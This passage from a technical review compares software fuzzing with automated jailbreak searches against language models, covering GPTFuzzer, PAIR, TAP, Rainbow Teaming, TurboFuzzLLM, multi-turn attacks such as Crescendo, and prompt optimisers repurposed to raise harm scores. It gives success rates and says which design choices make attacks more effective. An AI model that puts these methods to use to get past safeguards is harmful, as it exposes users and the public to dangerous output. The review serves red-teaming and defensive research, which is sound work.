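As a check, they count the distinct answers to each request, divide by the number of attempts and take the median over all requests. After the repair, the median was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main experiments. A low value is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't always mean the test is faulty, since a classifier that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time.

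A high value doesn't prove independence either, because a model can word the same refusal in many ways. Suppose one in 100 variations of a request always works and the others never do. Sending 100 random variations succeeds at least once 63% of the time, but choosing one at random and sending it 100 times succeeds only 1% of the time.

Biroli's formula separates new variations from repeated answers. If variation $a$ has a chance $p_a$ of producing a harmful answer, then $N$ random variations with $M$ answers to each succeed with probability

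$$1-\left(\mathbb{E}_a\!\left[(1-p_a)^M\right]\right)^N,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over variations. In Biroli's fits, extra answers to the same text were at first worth nearly as much as new variations. The benefit tailed off at somewhere between 2 and 15 answers for the four models with safety training.

Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts one useless answer in 1,000, 1,000 failed attempts will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that sent unchanged requests repeatedly. Every request counted as successful when the judge checked only for refusal phrases, compared with 50% when a language model was the judge and about 42% in an informal manual review. Even the lowest figure means a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

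The chance that an attempt succeeds can change during an attack. It drops to zero if the provider bans the account, so an attacker who plans 10,000 attempts may not get to make them all. It can also rise if the attacker uses earlier replies to choose better attempts. A formula based on the initial success rate then underestimates the risk.

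## What software fuzzing shows about mutation and feedback

Software testers automated the search for flaws long before anyone attacked language models this way. Their main method is fuzzing. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines it as repeatedly running a program on generated inputs that may be malformed. Most inputs do nothing useful, but some crash the program, and a crash can reveal a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

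In 1990, Barton Miller and colleagues fed random characters to the standard tools of the Unix operating system and crashed many of them. Black-box fuzzers like theirs record only whether the program crashed. White-box fuzzers analyse the program's code to work out which inputs would reach each part of it. Grey-box fuzzers skip this analysis but record which branches of the code each input passes through. *Large Language Models Based Fuzzing Techniques* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) dates the rise of grey-box fuzzing to between 2011 and 2015. The best-known grey-box fuzzer is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop).

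Most modern fuzzers run the same loop, which Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, set out as follows:

1. Start with a pool of inputs, called seeds. These may be sample files or a single empty file.
2. Choose a seed from the pool.
3. Mutate it, for example by changing a few characters at random.
4. Run the program on the result and record what happens.
5. If the new input did something interesting, such as reaching new code, add it to the pool.
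6. Go back to step 2 until time runs out or the search reaches its goal.

Step 5 makes this more than simple repetition, because an input that gets slightly further into the program becomes the starting point for later changes, even if it hasn't crashed anything yet.

The method is crude but effective. Klees and colleagues cite a 24-hour comparison in which AFL found 68 bugs and a much more sophisticated program analyser found 16. Google has fuzzed its own and other software continuously since 2016, and by 2020 it had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser alone, according to Böhme and Falk's *Fuzzing* (2020).

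### A lock with 20 switches

If a lock has 20 switches and opens in only one of its $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ possible settings, someone who sets every switch at random each time will need about 1.05 million tries on average.

Now suppose the lock also displays how many switches are set correctly. The user can flip one switch at a time, leaving it if the number rises and restoring it on the next try if the number falls. The first try gives a starting count, and the next 19 determine the correct positions of the first 19 switches. The starting count then reveals the position of the last switch, so the lock opens by the 21st try.

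Better guesses help much less than the display does:

| Method | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| Random guesses | 1,048,576 on average |
| Guesses that get each switch right 60% of the time | about 27,000 on average |
| Guesses that get each switch right 75% of the time | about 315 on average |
| Flipping a random switch and keeping the change if the count rises | about 59 on average |
| Flipping each switch in turn | 21 at most |

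A guesser who can't see the display would have to get about 82% of the switches right to match someone who can see it and flips switches at random. In *MC2*, Shah, She and colleagues study fuzzing as this kind of search, where each query returns information such as how close an input is to a chosen part of the program.

Code coverage gives weaker feedback than the display, but it can still be enough. Böhme (2023) described a program that crashes on only one four-character input. Each character has 256 possible values, so random guessing takes about 4 billion tries. But the program checks the characters one after another, and each correct one leads into a new branch. A mutation that changes one random character to a random value has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next one right. The fuzzer also has to pick the most advanced seed from a pool that grows by one at each stage, so the four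 stages take an average of 1,024, 2,048, 3,072 and 4,096 tries, or about 10,000 in total. A rule that favours seeds on rarely used paths cuts this to about 4,000.

If the program compared all four characters in one step, the fuzzer couldn't distinguish three correct characters from none and would again need 4 billion guesses. A good seed can make feedback unnecessary. If the starting input has only one wrong character, blind mutation finds the crash in about 1,000 tries.

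Klees and colleagues found that seeds matter when they ran AFL on FFmpeg, a video-processing program, for 24 hours at a time, with and without coverage tracking. Starting from an empty file, AFL found a median of 382.5 crashing inputs with tracking and none without it. Starting from a valid video file, it found 102 with tracking and 5,000 without. Feedback therefore doesn't always increase the number of crashing inputs, although many of them can come from the same bug.

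### Combining fuzzers

*UNIFUZZ* (2020) presents a platform for comparing fuzzers that includes 35 fuzzers and 20 real programs. It reports that no fuzzer always did better than the others, which gives testers a reason to run several.

*EnFuzz* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) went further and made the fuzzers exchange seeds. In the paper's example, a program takes two pieces of text and crashes only if each contains the right phrase. One fuzzer is good at finding the first phrase and another at finding the second. Neither can cause the crash alone, and running them side by side without sharing seeds doesn't help. But if the first fuzzer passes on an input that contains its phrase, the second can add the missing phrase and cause the crash. An attacker faces the same problem with the filter and the refusal-trained model in the earlier example, since each transformation gets past only one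 of them.

In EnFuzz, each fuzzer keeps its own pool and sends any input that reaches new code or causes a new crash to a shared one. Every 120 seconds, a monitor passes useful inputs from the shared pool to the other fuzzers. The team tested this on 24 real programs, with ten runs of 24 hours each. Every contestant had four processor cores, so a fuzzer competing alone ran on all four. These are the average numbers of bugs found:

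| Fuzzers | Bugs |
|---|---|
| AFL alone | 34 |
| libFuzzer alone (the best single fuzzer) | 37 |
| AFL, AFLFast and FairFuzz, without seed sharing | 12 |
| The same three, with seed sharing | 37 |
| The same three and QSYM, with seed sharing | 41 |
| The same three and libFuzzer, with seed sharing | 53 |
| AFL, AFLFast, libFuzzer and Radamsa, with seed sharing | 60 |

Sharing seeds tripled the number of bugs that AFL, AFLFast and FairFuzz found. However, to show an interaction gain as defined earlier, a combination must also beat its best component run on the full budget. AFL alone found 34 bugs on that budget, partly because its parallel copies also share seeds, so the gain was at most 3 bugs. AFLFast and FairFuzz are modified versions of AFL, and combining such similar fuzzers added little. Adding libFuzzer, which measures code coverage differently, helped far more.

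The full combination found 23 more bugs than libFuzzer, but cooperation may explain only part of that lead. If you count only the best of its four fuzzers on each program, the total is 53 bugs, so a tester who knew in advance which fuzzer suited which program could have come close to the combination's 60 without combining any. Real testers don't know this, so the combination is still useful, but some of its advantage resembles that of combining cancer drugs that work on different patients.

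EnFuzz sometimes did worse than one of its members, although Chen and colleagues write that it always outperforms them. On one program, libFuzzer found two bugs and EnFuzz found one. On another, libFuzzer reached 4,016 branches and EnFuzz reached 3,644. In a separate test on four small programs with artificial bugs, QSYM alone found 1,170 bugs, and adding three other fuzzers raised the total only to 1,178. QSYM can solve for the inputs that satisfy difficult checks, and on those programs it left little for the others to find.

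Language models have since become fuzzing components too. Huang and colleagues describe ChatFuzz, in which a model writes variations on a seed and an ordinary grey-box fuzzer selects which to keep. Two other systems use the more expensive GPT-4 to analyse the software or its documentation, and a smaller model, StarCoder, to write the many test inputs. InputBlaster, a tool for testing mobile apps, has a language model write small programs that each produce a batch of inputs, so the tool doesn't have to call the model for each input.

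Entrants in the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, also combined fuzzers with language models. But the contest compared complete systems, so it can't show how much of the result came from combining the two.

### Unreliable comparisons

Klees and colleagues examined 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. To see whether such problems could lead to wrong conclusions, they then compared the fuzzers AFL and AFLFast in experiments that took more than 50,000 hours of processor time.

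Chance alone could reverse the result of a comparison between two fuzzers. More than half of the papers didn't state how many times the researchers had run each fuzzer, which probably means they ran it once. On a program called nm, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800. Across 30 runs, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast.

The length of the test also affected which fuzzer did better. In another experiment on nm, with different seeds, AFLFast was ahead after six hours, but after 24 hours AFL had found 14 crashing inputs and AFLFast only 8. Both differences were statistically significant, so a team could have reported either fuzzer as the winner by choosing when to stop.

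The most serious problem was how crashes were counted. AFL treats a crash as new if the input took a sufficiently different path through the code. By that rule, the fuzzers had found 57,142 different crashing inputs for one program. Klees and colleagues ran all of them on 812 later versions of the program to see which repair stopped each crash. Nine repairs stopped nearly all of the crashes. AFLFast had found significantly more crashing inputs than AFL, but its lead in actual bugs was small enough to be due to chance.

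A common alternative groups crashes by the functions that were running when the program failed. This method still counted 595 bugs when there were only nine, and it sometimes merged different bugs. Chen and colleagues used a coarser version for EnFuzz, so their totals are approximate, and a difference of two or three bugs means little.

The same problem could affect jailbreak testing, since a thousand successful prompts may all exploit a few weaknesses.

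Researchers were slow to act on these warnings. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) found that none of the fuzzing papers it reviewed followed all the recommended practices. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, still found a "surprising disregard" of the guidelines on statistical tests and systematic errors.

### The price of the next bug

Böhme and Falk used fuzzing runs on almost 300 programs to study what a tester gains from more computing power. Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs. But to find more bugs in the same time, a tester must multiply the number of machines for each equal-sized batch of new bugs. If 100 times as many machines find five new bugs, finding the next five takes another 100 times as many.

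The explanation is similar to the one for why coverage curves flatten over repeated jailbreak attempts. The chance that at least one of $n$ random inputs triggers a given bug follows the same formula as the chance that at least one of $n$ jailbreak attempts succeeds on a given request. The expected number of different bugs found, $S(n)$, is the sum of these chances over all the bugs.

Suppose bugs are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, with as many between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. The density of bugs with chance $p$ is then $c/p$ for some constant $c$, and doubling the number of inputs adds

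$$S(2n)-S(n)\approx\int_0^\infty\frac{c}{p}\left(e^{-np}-e^{-2np}\right)dp=c\ln 2.$$

The result doesn't depend on $n$, so every doubling adds the same number of discovered bugs, even though each takes twice as much fuzzing as the one before. Real programs have a finite number of bugs, so this can hold only over a limited range.

Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by speeding up the clock on recorded runs. This assumes that machines can share their results without any overhead, so a real search would probably need more machines than the simulation suggests. Progress was also less regular on some programs. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code than eight did. On libxml2, progress sped up again after an apparent slowdown, so a flat curve doesn't guarantee that a search will find nothing more.

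This pattern favours a defender who fuzzes first and fixes the bugs they find. An attacker with the same fuzzer and somewhat more computing power would find few of the remaining bugs. The advantage may not hold against an attacker with a different fuzzer, because bugs that one fuzzer finds extremely rarely can be ones that another finds often. For the same reason, a tester whose search has slowed may gain more from adding a new component than from buying more machines.

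### When a search finds nothing

A fuzzing run that causes no crash leaves a residual risk, which is the chance that the next input would trigger a bug. With no crashes to count, the tester can estimate this risk from the rate at which inputs still reach new code. Böhme introduced this approach in *STADS* (2018), borrowing methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see.

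The simplest is the Good–Turing estimator. If $f_1$ is the number of code elements that exactly one of $n$ inputs has reached, the estimate is

$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why, suppose we remove each input in turn and count the elements that no other input reached. The total is $f_1$, the number of elements reached by exactly one input, so each input adds $f_1/n$ new elements on average. With 20 such elements after 10,000 inputs, the next input should reach about 0.002 new elements. An undiscovered bug would count as a new element, so under the method's assumptions the chance of triggering one is no higher than that.

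This limit can be far too high. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), a run has four such elements after 99 inputs, so the estimate is 0.04. The 100th input then enters an unexplored part of the program and reaches about a thousand new elements. The estimate jumps to 10.21, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. The paper's method starts by counting the inputs that reached at least one such element, rather than the elements themselves. The example has three such inputs out of 100, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the full method's median error was one-fifth of Good–Turing's.

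Feedback causes an error in the other direction. A grey-box fuzzer uses its discoveries to get closer to a bug, so its chance of triggering that bug rises. On the lock with a display, for example, flipping one random switch can't open the lock until only one switch is wrong, and then it has a 1 in 20 chance. Both methods assume that what the search has learned doesn't affect its chance of finding something new. Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for black-box fuzzing therefore substantially understate the risk. A tester who relies on them might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

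Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the fuzzer that produced it. In the two-phrase example, each fuzzer could run alone indefinitely while its estimated risk fell towards zero, but the two could cause the crash soon after they started sharing seeds. Statistical bounds on jailbreak searches are likewise limited to the search that produced them.

### How language models differ

A crash is easy to recognise, but someone has to judge whether a model's answer is harmful, and that judgement may be wrong. Weaknesses are also harder to count in a model than in software. Klees and colleagues could group crashes by the fix that stopped them, but retraining a model changes its responses to many requests at once and may not isolate a single weakness.

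Fuzzers also work under much easier conditions. They can run thousands of tests a second on a copy of the program, without risking an account ban. A search that needs 10,000 tries is therefore trivial in fuzzing but may be impractical against a monitored service.

Fuzzing a language model differs from fuzzing ordinary software mainly in the feedback. A language model runs largely the same code whether it helps or refuses, so code coverage gives almost no indication of how close an attempt came to succeeding. GPTFuzzer, which applies the fuzzing loop to jailbreaks, instead relies on a judge of the model's answers. If the judge reports only success or failure, an attacker who hasn't yet succeeded can't tell which failed attempts came closer.

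However, safeguards can themselves reveal partial progress. If an attacker can tell whether a filter blocked a request or the model refused it, they can keep attempts that get past the filter and modify them further, even if the model refuses them. OpenAI's outside red teamers had this information. Withholding it from ordinary users makes this kind of search harder, unless differences in response time or wording reveal it.

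## Search guided by a judge, applied to language models

A fuzzer keeps the inputs that get further into a program and builds on them. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted this method to language models by replacing three parts. Written attempts replaced program inputs. A language model rewrote those attempts, because a fuzzer's random edits tend to turn ordinary text into nonsense. A judge decided which attempts had succeeded, because a harmful answer doesn't crash anything.

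The Best-of-N results later showed that random character changes can also work, but a language model can make much larger changes and still produce readable text.

### The shared loop

The loop that Nasr and colleagues describe is easier to take apart in symbols. Let $x$ be the harmful request, $T$ the target, $J$ the judge and $P_t$ everything the program has stored after $t$ rounds. In each round, a selection rule picks an earlier attempt $m_t$, the generator $G$ turns it into a new attempt $a_t$, and the judge gives the target's answer a score $s_t$:

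$$m_t=\mathrm{Select}(P_t),\quad a_t\sim G(m_t),\quad s_t=J\bigl(x,T(a_t)\bigr),\quad P_{t+1}=\mathrm{Update}(P_t,a_t,s_t).$$

The search can only find attempts that the generator produces, whatever the selection rule. The judge makes attempts comparable, the selection rule determines where the next queries go, and the update determines what information later rounds can use.

If the selection rule ignores the judge's scores, the search becomes repeated attempts, with the judge used only to identify successes. The most direct way to measure what the search adds is therefore to run it twice on the same budget, once using the scores for selection and once ignoring them.

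Some attacks get more feedback than a yes or no by having the judge give a score on a scale, or by showing the attacker model the target's full answer. Others try the same text on many requests and count the successes.

### Four search rules

GPTFuzzer uses the last of these methods. It works with templates, texts into which an attacker can insert any request. Yu and colleagues started with a pool of 77 human-written templates. In each round, ChatGPT creates a new template by imitating the style of an old one, merging two, or lengthening, shortening or rephrasing one. The new template joins the pool if it gets the target model to comply with at least one request.

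To choose what to mutate next, the program has to weigh templates that have done well against ones it has hardly tried. A standard rule picks the template with the highest value of

$$\bar r+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the template's average reward, $n$ is how often the program has picked it, $N$ is the number of rounds so far and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and 100 rounds have passed. A template picked 40 times with an average reward of 0.3 gets a value of 0.54. One picked three times with an average of 0.1 gets 0.86, so the program tries the neglected one.

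This rule can still spend too long on the descendants of a few early successes. GPTFuzzer therefore arranges the templates in a family tree and works down it using the same formula. It sometimes stops early at an older template, and it gives a smaller reward for successes deep in the tree.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which works without a pool. An attacker model writes an attempt, reads the target's answer and the judge's verdict, and writes an improved version. PAIR runs 30 of these conversations side by side and stops each after three attempts, so it sends at most 90 queries per request.

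Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR by adding branching and pruning. Their method, TAP, has the attacker model write four revisions of each surviving attempt. A second model discards any revision that no longer asks for the original information, which saves queries to the target. The target answers the rest, and the judge scores the answers from 1 to 10. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) writes the selection step as

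$$S_{t+1}=\mathrm{TopK}_W\bigl(\mathcal P^{(t)}_{\text{valid}};\,r\bigr),$$

which means that of the valid candidates $\mathcal P^{(t)}_{\text{valid}}$, the $W$ with the highest scores $r$ survive. TAP keeps ten and stops after ten rounds or at the first success.

A search that keeps only the highest scorers may end up with many versions of one idea. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the best attempt of each kind. It uses a grid of 100 cells, with ten categories of harm along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. In each round, a language model takes an attempt from one cell and rewrites it to fit another. The judge compares the target's answers to the new attempt and to the one already in that cell, and the search keeps the attempt that drew the more harmful answer. Samvelyan and colleagues chose comparisons over scores partly because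 once an attempt reaches the top of a fixed scale, the judge can't score a better one any higher. A successor, *RainbowPlus* (2025), stores several attempts in each cell.

These are some of the original results, all on models that are now long out of date:

| Attack | Target | Budget | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 50,000 queries for 100 requests | Small classifier trained for the task | Five best templates together broke 87% of requests |
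| PAIR | GPT-4 | Up to 90 queries per request | Llama Guard | Broke 48% of 100 requests |
| TAP | GPT-4 | 28.8 queries per request on average | GPT-4 | Broke 90% of 50 requests |
| Rainbow Teaming | Llama 2-chat 7B | 2,000 rounds | GPT-4 | About 92% of the 100 stored attempts worked |

The table can't show which attack is strongest. Rainbow Teaming's figure is a share of attempts that had already survived selection, and its language model wrote the harmful requests as well as the disguises. PAIR's judge missed 47% of the successes that human experts had identified, while GPT-4 missed 7%. When Mehrotra and colleagues ran PAIR on the same 50 requests as TAP, also with GPT-4 as the judge, it succeeded on 60% of them, which put TAP's lead at 30 percentage points rather than 42.

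The results also depended heavily on the target model. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, but on 4% against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2.

### What selection adds

Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer against Llama-2-7B-Chat with four selection rules, giving each the same 50,000 queries, mutations and judge:

| How the program picked the next template | Requests broken by the best template | Requests broken by the five best |
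|---|---|---|
| In rotation | 29% | 59% |
| At random | 37% | 55% |
| By the standard formula | 55% | 81% |
| By tree search | 60% | 87% |

Using the scores raised the success rate of the five best templates by at least 22 percentage points, and extra queries can't explain the gain. The tree search's lead over the standard formula is small enough to be due to chance. Variety in the mutations also mattered. With only one kind of mutation, the five best templates succeeded on 49% to 72% of requests, and merging two templates was the most successful kind.

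Another of the paper's results shows that repeated mutation can turn failed templates into successful ones with almost no help from feedback. Of the 77 original templates, 47 had failed on all 100 requests. Starting from only those 47, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 21 of the 46 requests for which every original template had failed, using up to 500 queries for each. Each run ended at its first success, so until then every score was zero and no new template had joined the pool. The selection rule could therefore do little more than spread attempts across the seeds.

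It isn't clear how much the failed templates contributed, because Yu and colleagues didn't test templates that ChatGPT wrote from scratch for comparison. Good seeds did help. Starting from the five best original templates, GPTFuzzer succeeded on all 46 requests, with an average of 22 queries each.

PAIR also relies less on feedback than its design suggests. Most of its successes came on the first or second attempt in a conversation, partly because the easier requests drop out early. Further revisions helped less and less, and in conversations of more than 50 attempts, the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Chao and colleagues therefore chose many short conversations over a few long ones. When they removed the instruction that makes the attacker model assess how to improve each attempt, success on Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%. But the unmodified version scored only 88% in the main experiment,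 so the drop may be noise.

TAP provides stronger evidence for selection. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP broke 42 of 50 requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Mehrotra and colleagues compared it with a version that didn't branch, which they repeated 40 times per request so that it wouldn't run short of attempts. That version broke only 24 requests despite sending more queries, 33.1 on average. TAP without the filter for off-topic revisions broke 36 requests and needed 55.4 queries on average. The difference between 36 and 42 could be chance, but the filter clearly saved queries.

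Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether an attempt from one cell of the grid helps fill another. Attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded less often when the program ignored stored attempts or rewrote them only within their own cells. A partly successful attack in one category can therefore be a useful starting point in another, much as a seed from one fuzzer can help a different fuzzer.

### Removing one part at a time

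Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TURBOFUZZLLM*, made several upgrades to GPTFuzzer and measured the effect of removing each one. They ran GPTFuzzer and the upgraded program, TurboFuzzLLM, against GPT-4o on 200 harmful requests, with the same mutator model and judge and a total of 4,000 queries, or 20 per request. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 28% of the requests and TurboFuzzLLM on 98%.

The upgraded program has five new kinds of mutation and learns which mutations and templates to use. It stops testing a template early once the template has failed on about a tenth of the requests. Before any mutation begins, a warm-up stage tests the original templates.

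| Version | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| TurboFuzzLLM | 98% |
| Without the warm-up | 93% |
| Without learned selection | 76% |
| Without the new mutations | 54% |
| Without the early exit or the warm-up | 42% |
| Without the early exit | 31% |
| GPTFuzzer | 28% |
| GPTFuzzer with 20,000 queries | 69% |

The early exit made the biggest difference, although it doesn't improve the attempts. Testing a template on all 200 requests takes 200 queries, so a limit of 4,000 queries covers only 20 templates. With the early exit, a useless template takes about 20 queries, so the program can try around ten times as many templates.

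Removing the early exit alone hurt performance more than removing it together with the warm-up, probably because without the early exit the warm-up spends much of the budget on original templates that don't work. Removing the new mutations lowered performance by 44 points, removing learned selection lowered it by 22, and removing both the early exit and the warm-up lowered it by 56. These losses add up to 122 points, but the whole gap between the two programs is only 70. Each upgrade contributes more when the others are present, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to each one.

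Removing either of two new mutations that use a language model made little difference, and the program still broke at least 93% of requests. Removing a third, which copies a successful series of changes from one template to another, lowered the figure to 61%. Removing a fixed edit that needs no language model lowered it to 69%, so one of the components that use the least compute was also among the most useful.

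Giving GPTFuzzer five times as many queries closed 41 points of the 70-point gap. The other 29 points can't come from extra queries, because TurboFuzzLLM used only a fifth as many as GPTFuzzer. They don't all come from a better search either, since some of the new mutations use techniques that other researchers had already found effective. Goel and colleagues report a single figure for each version and no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

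A search like this can produce templates that work on new requests without further changes. The best template it found against GPT-4o succeeded on 69% of 100 new requests, and the five best together succeeded on 92%. For the other five targets, the best template succeeded on between 75% and 91%. That would meet FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak if the requests had all come from one domain. An attacker can therefore run the search once and then reuse the result with about one query per request.

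Developers can also use the prompts found by a search to train a model to resist attacks. Goel and colleagues trained Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, to give safe answers to 1,171 prompts that had broken it. A new search then succeeded on 26% of requests, down from 100%. The test used the same 200 requests that had supplied part of the training data, so the improvement on unfamiliar requests may be smaller.

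### Taking multi-turn attacks apart

Some attacks build up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides five published attacks of this kind into interchangeable modules. A strategy sets the general course of the conversation, and a generator writes each message. A judge scores the answers, a refiner rewrites messages that fail, and a flow controller decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop.

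The published attacks had used different budgets and judges, so the team first compared them on equal terms. These are the shares of 159 requests that each attack broke on GPT-4o:

| Attack | Up to 50 queries, attack's own judge | Up to 10 queries, three judges must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% |
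| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo rose from fourth place to first. ActorBreaker depended heavily on its query budget, falling to 30.8% with 10 queries even when scored by its own judge. Nearly all of Foot-In-The-Door's fall came from the stricter judging.

The team then started from Crescendo and swapped in modules from the other attacks, first the generator, then the refiner, then the flow controller. At each stage they kept the module that worked best. The choice of generator made the most difference, and Crescendo's own was the strongest. Better refinement and flow control gave moderate gains.

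This procedure tests only a small share of the possible combinations, and only on GPT-4o. Some modules also had to be simplified to fit together. For example, ActorBreaker's generator normally prepares several lines of attack but could use only one here. Crescendo's generator needed no changes, which may explain part of its advantage.

Another experiment compared two ways of varying attacks between runs. XTeaming plans a different strategy for each run, while Crescendo uses one fixed strategy and relies on randomness in the attacker model's wording. With the same refiner and flow controller, Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and XTeaming's caught up over 15 runs. Planning different strategies gave no lasting advantage over repeated random attempts with a good generator.

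Zhang, Wei and colleagues combined Crescendo's generator with XTeaming's refiner and flow controller. They called the result CrescendoX and tested it on 21 targets with up to 20 queries per request. It did better than both source attacks on 19 targets. On the other two, the Claude models, Crescendo alone did slightly better.

| Target | CrescendoX | Crescendo | XTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 65.4% | 28.3% | 23.3% |
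| GPT-5 | 38.7% | 25.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 78.6% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5% | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 21.4% | 0.6% |

The margins vary widely. On Gemini 3 Pro, CrescendoX succeeded on 101 requests and Crescendo on 100, so counting 19 wins makes the combination look more consistent than it was. But a lead on so many targets is hard to attribute to chance, especially since the team had chosen the modules using only GPT-4o.

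To prove an interaction gain, a combined attack must break more requests than its two source attacks would if run separately. CrescendoX did this on Qwen 3.5 Flash, where it broke 104 requests. Crescendo broke 45 and XTeaming 37, so running both would have broken at most 82. This was the only one of the 21 targets on which CrescendoX broke more requests than the sum of the two.

Even there, extra queries may explain part of the difference. Each of the three attacks could use up to 20 queries, but they didn't necessarily use the same number. Crescendo's flow controller retries only after an outright refusal, so a conversation can end after five queries. XTeaming's also retries when the score fails to improve, which lets CrescendoX use more of its 20 queries. A fairer test would let Crescendo start new conversations until it had used all 20. The experiment with repeated runs suggests this would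 have raised its success rate, though nobody has measured whether it would close the 59-request gap.

### Searches with and without a control

Developers already use prompt optimisers, programs that automatically rewrite a model's instructions to improve its performance on ordinary tasks. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) used three of them to make models more harmful. Each optimiser rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. GPT-5.1 rated the danger of each answer from 0 to 1, and the optimisers searched for prompts that raised this rating.

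The most successful optimiser raised the average danger score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 0.09 to 0.79. The score rose from 0.22 to 0.62 for Llama 4 Maverick, from 0.05 to 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.65 to 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker can therefore find attacks with a tool made for harmless work, without a specialised search program, once a judge rewards the tool for harmful answers.

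These figures are average scores, so they don't show how many requests succeeded. Ordinary chatbot users usually can't change the system prompt, but developers building on the model can. GPT-5.1 both guided the search and judged the final results, so the optimisers may partly have learned what it scores highly. Shamsi and colleagues checked 25 of its ratings by hand and agreed with them.

The study also has no control for the number of attempts. It compares the optimised instructions with the single starting instruction. Writing the same number of new instructions without using scores to guide them, then keeping the highest-scoring one, would probably have raised the danger score too. The published results can't show by how much.

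*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did include such a control. Its attacker model receives a harmful request and one or more tactics from a public collection of about 50,000 requests and 13,000 tactics. An earlier system, WildTeaming, combines them at random. The new method uses a small neural network, with 2,201 adjustable numbers in its simplest version, to choose among 500 random combinations before each attempt.

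For each combination $k$, the network estimates an average reward $\mu_k$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_k$. The program then draws a random score

$$\hat r_k\sim\mathcal N(\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$$

and uses the combination with the highest one. A combination can win because the network expects it to succeed or because the network is still unsure about it. After each attempt, the judge's verdict updates the network.

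Both methods made 10,000 attempts at each target with the same attacker model and judge. Zymet and colleagues tried a cautious version of their method, which explores more, and an aggressive version, which concentrates on what has already worked. These are success rates per attempt:

| Target | Random choice | Cautious learning | Aggressive learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 36% | 57% |
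| Llama-3-70B | 9% | 16% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% | 25% | 56% |

On Llama-3-70B, learning from the scores produced about five times as many successes from the same number of attempts. The search almost certainly made the difference, but the network could choose the harmful request as well as the tactics, so it could raise its success rate by favouring requests that the target answers readily. The program blocks a combination once it has succeeded but allows the same request with other tactics. Zymet and colleagues report that their method also found a more diverse set of attacks than random choice did, but the success rates don't show whether it would succeed on more requests from a fixed list.

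He and colleagues did use a fixed list. On Llama-3.1-8B, their guided search beat random text changes with five queries per request but not with 100. The two methods used different generators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. It does show that an attacker who can make 100 queries may not need guided search, while one who risks losing an account after a few queries has much more to gain from it.

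## What happens when attack techniques are chained

A guided search chooses its attempts better, but each attempt may still rely on a single technique. An attacker can also combine several techniques in one attempt. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) labelled jailbreak conversations by technique, and most needed more than one label. Combining techniques is therefore common, but it may not help. Two of the techniques succeeded in about 30% of conversations when used alone, while four broad families of technique, including combined uses, succeeded in 12% to 24%. The comparison isn't fair, because people may add techniques only when a request proves difficult. To find out whether a combination helps, an experiment has to test the combination and each of its techniques alone on the same requests.

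### Every pair of 12 transformations

Bugnot and colleagues tested their 132 ordered pairs on a DeepSeek chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. A separate language model carried out each transformation by following fixed instructions. The team chose these old models partly because stricter ones might have blocked all the weaker attacks, leaving no differences to measure. An attempt counted as successful only if one classifier labelled the answer unsafe and another labelled it as doing what the original request asked.

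One transformation was by far the strongest on all three targets. These are the shares of the 520 requests that succeeded with one attempt each:

| Transformation used alone | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| Second strongest | 16.3% | 24.4% | 13.9% |
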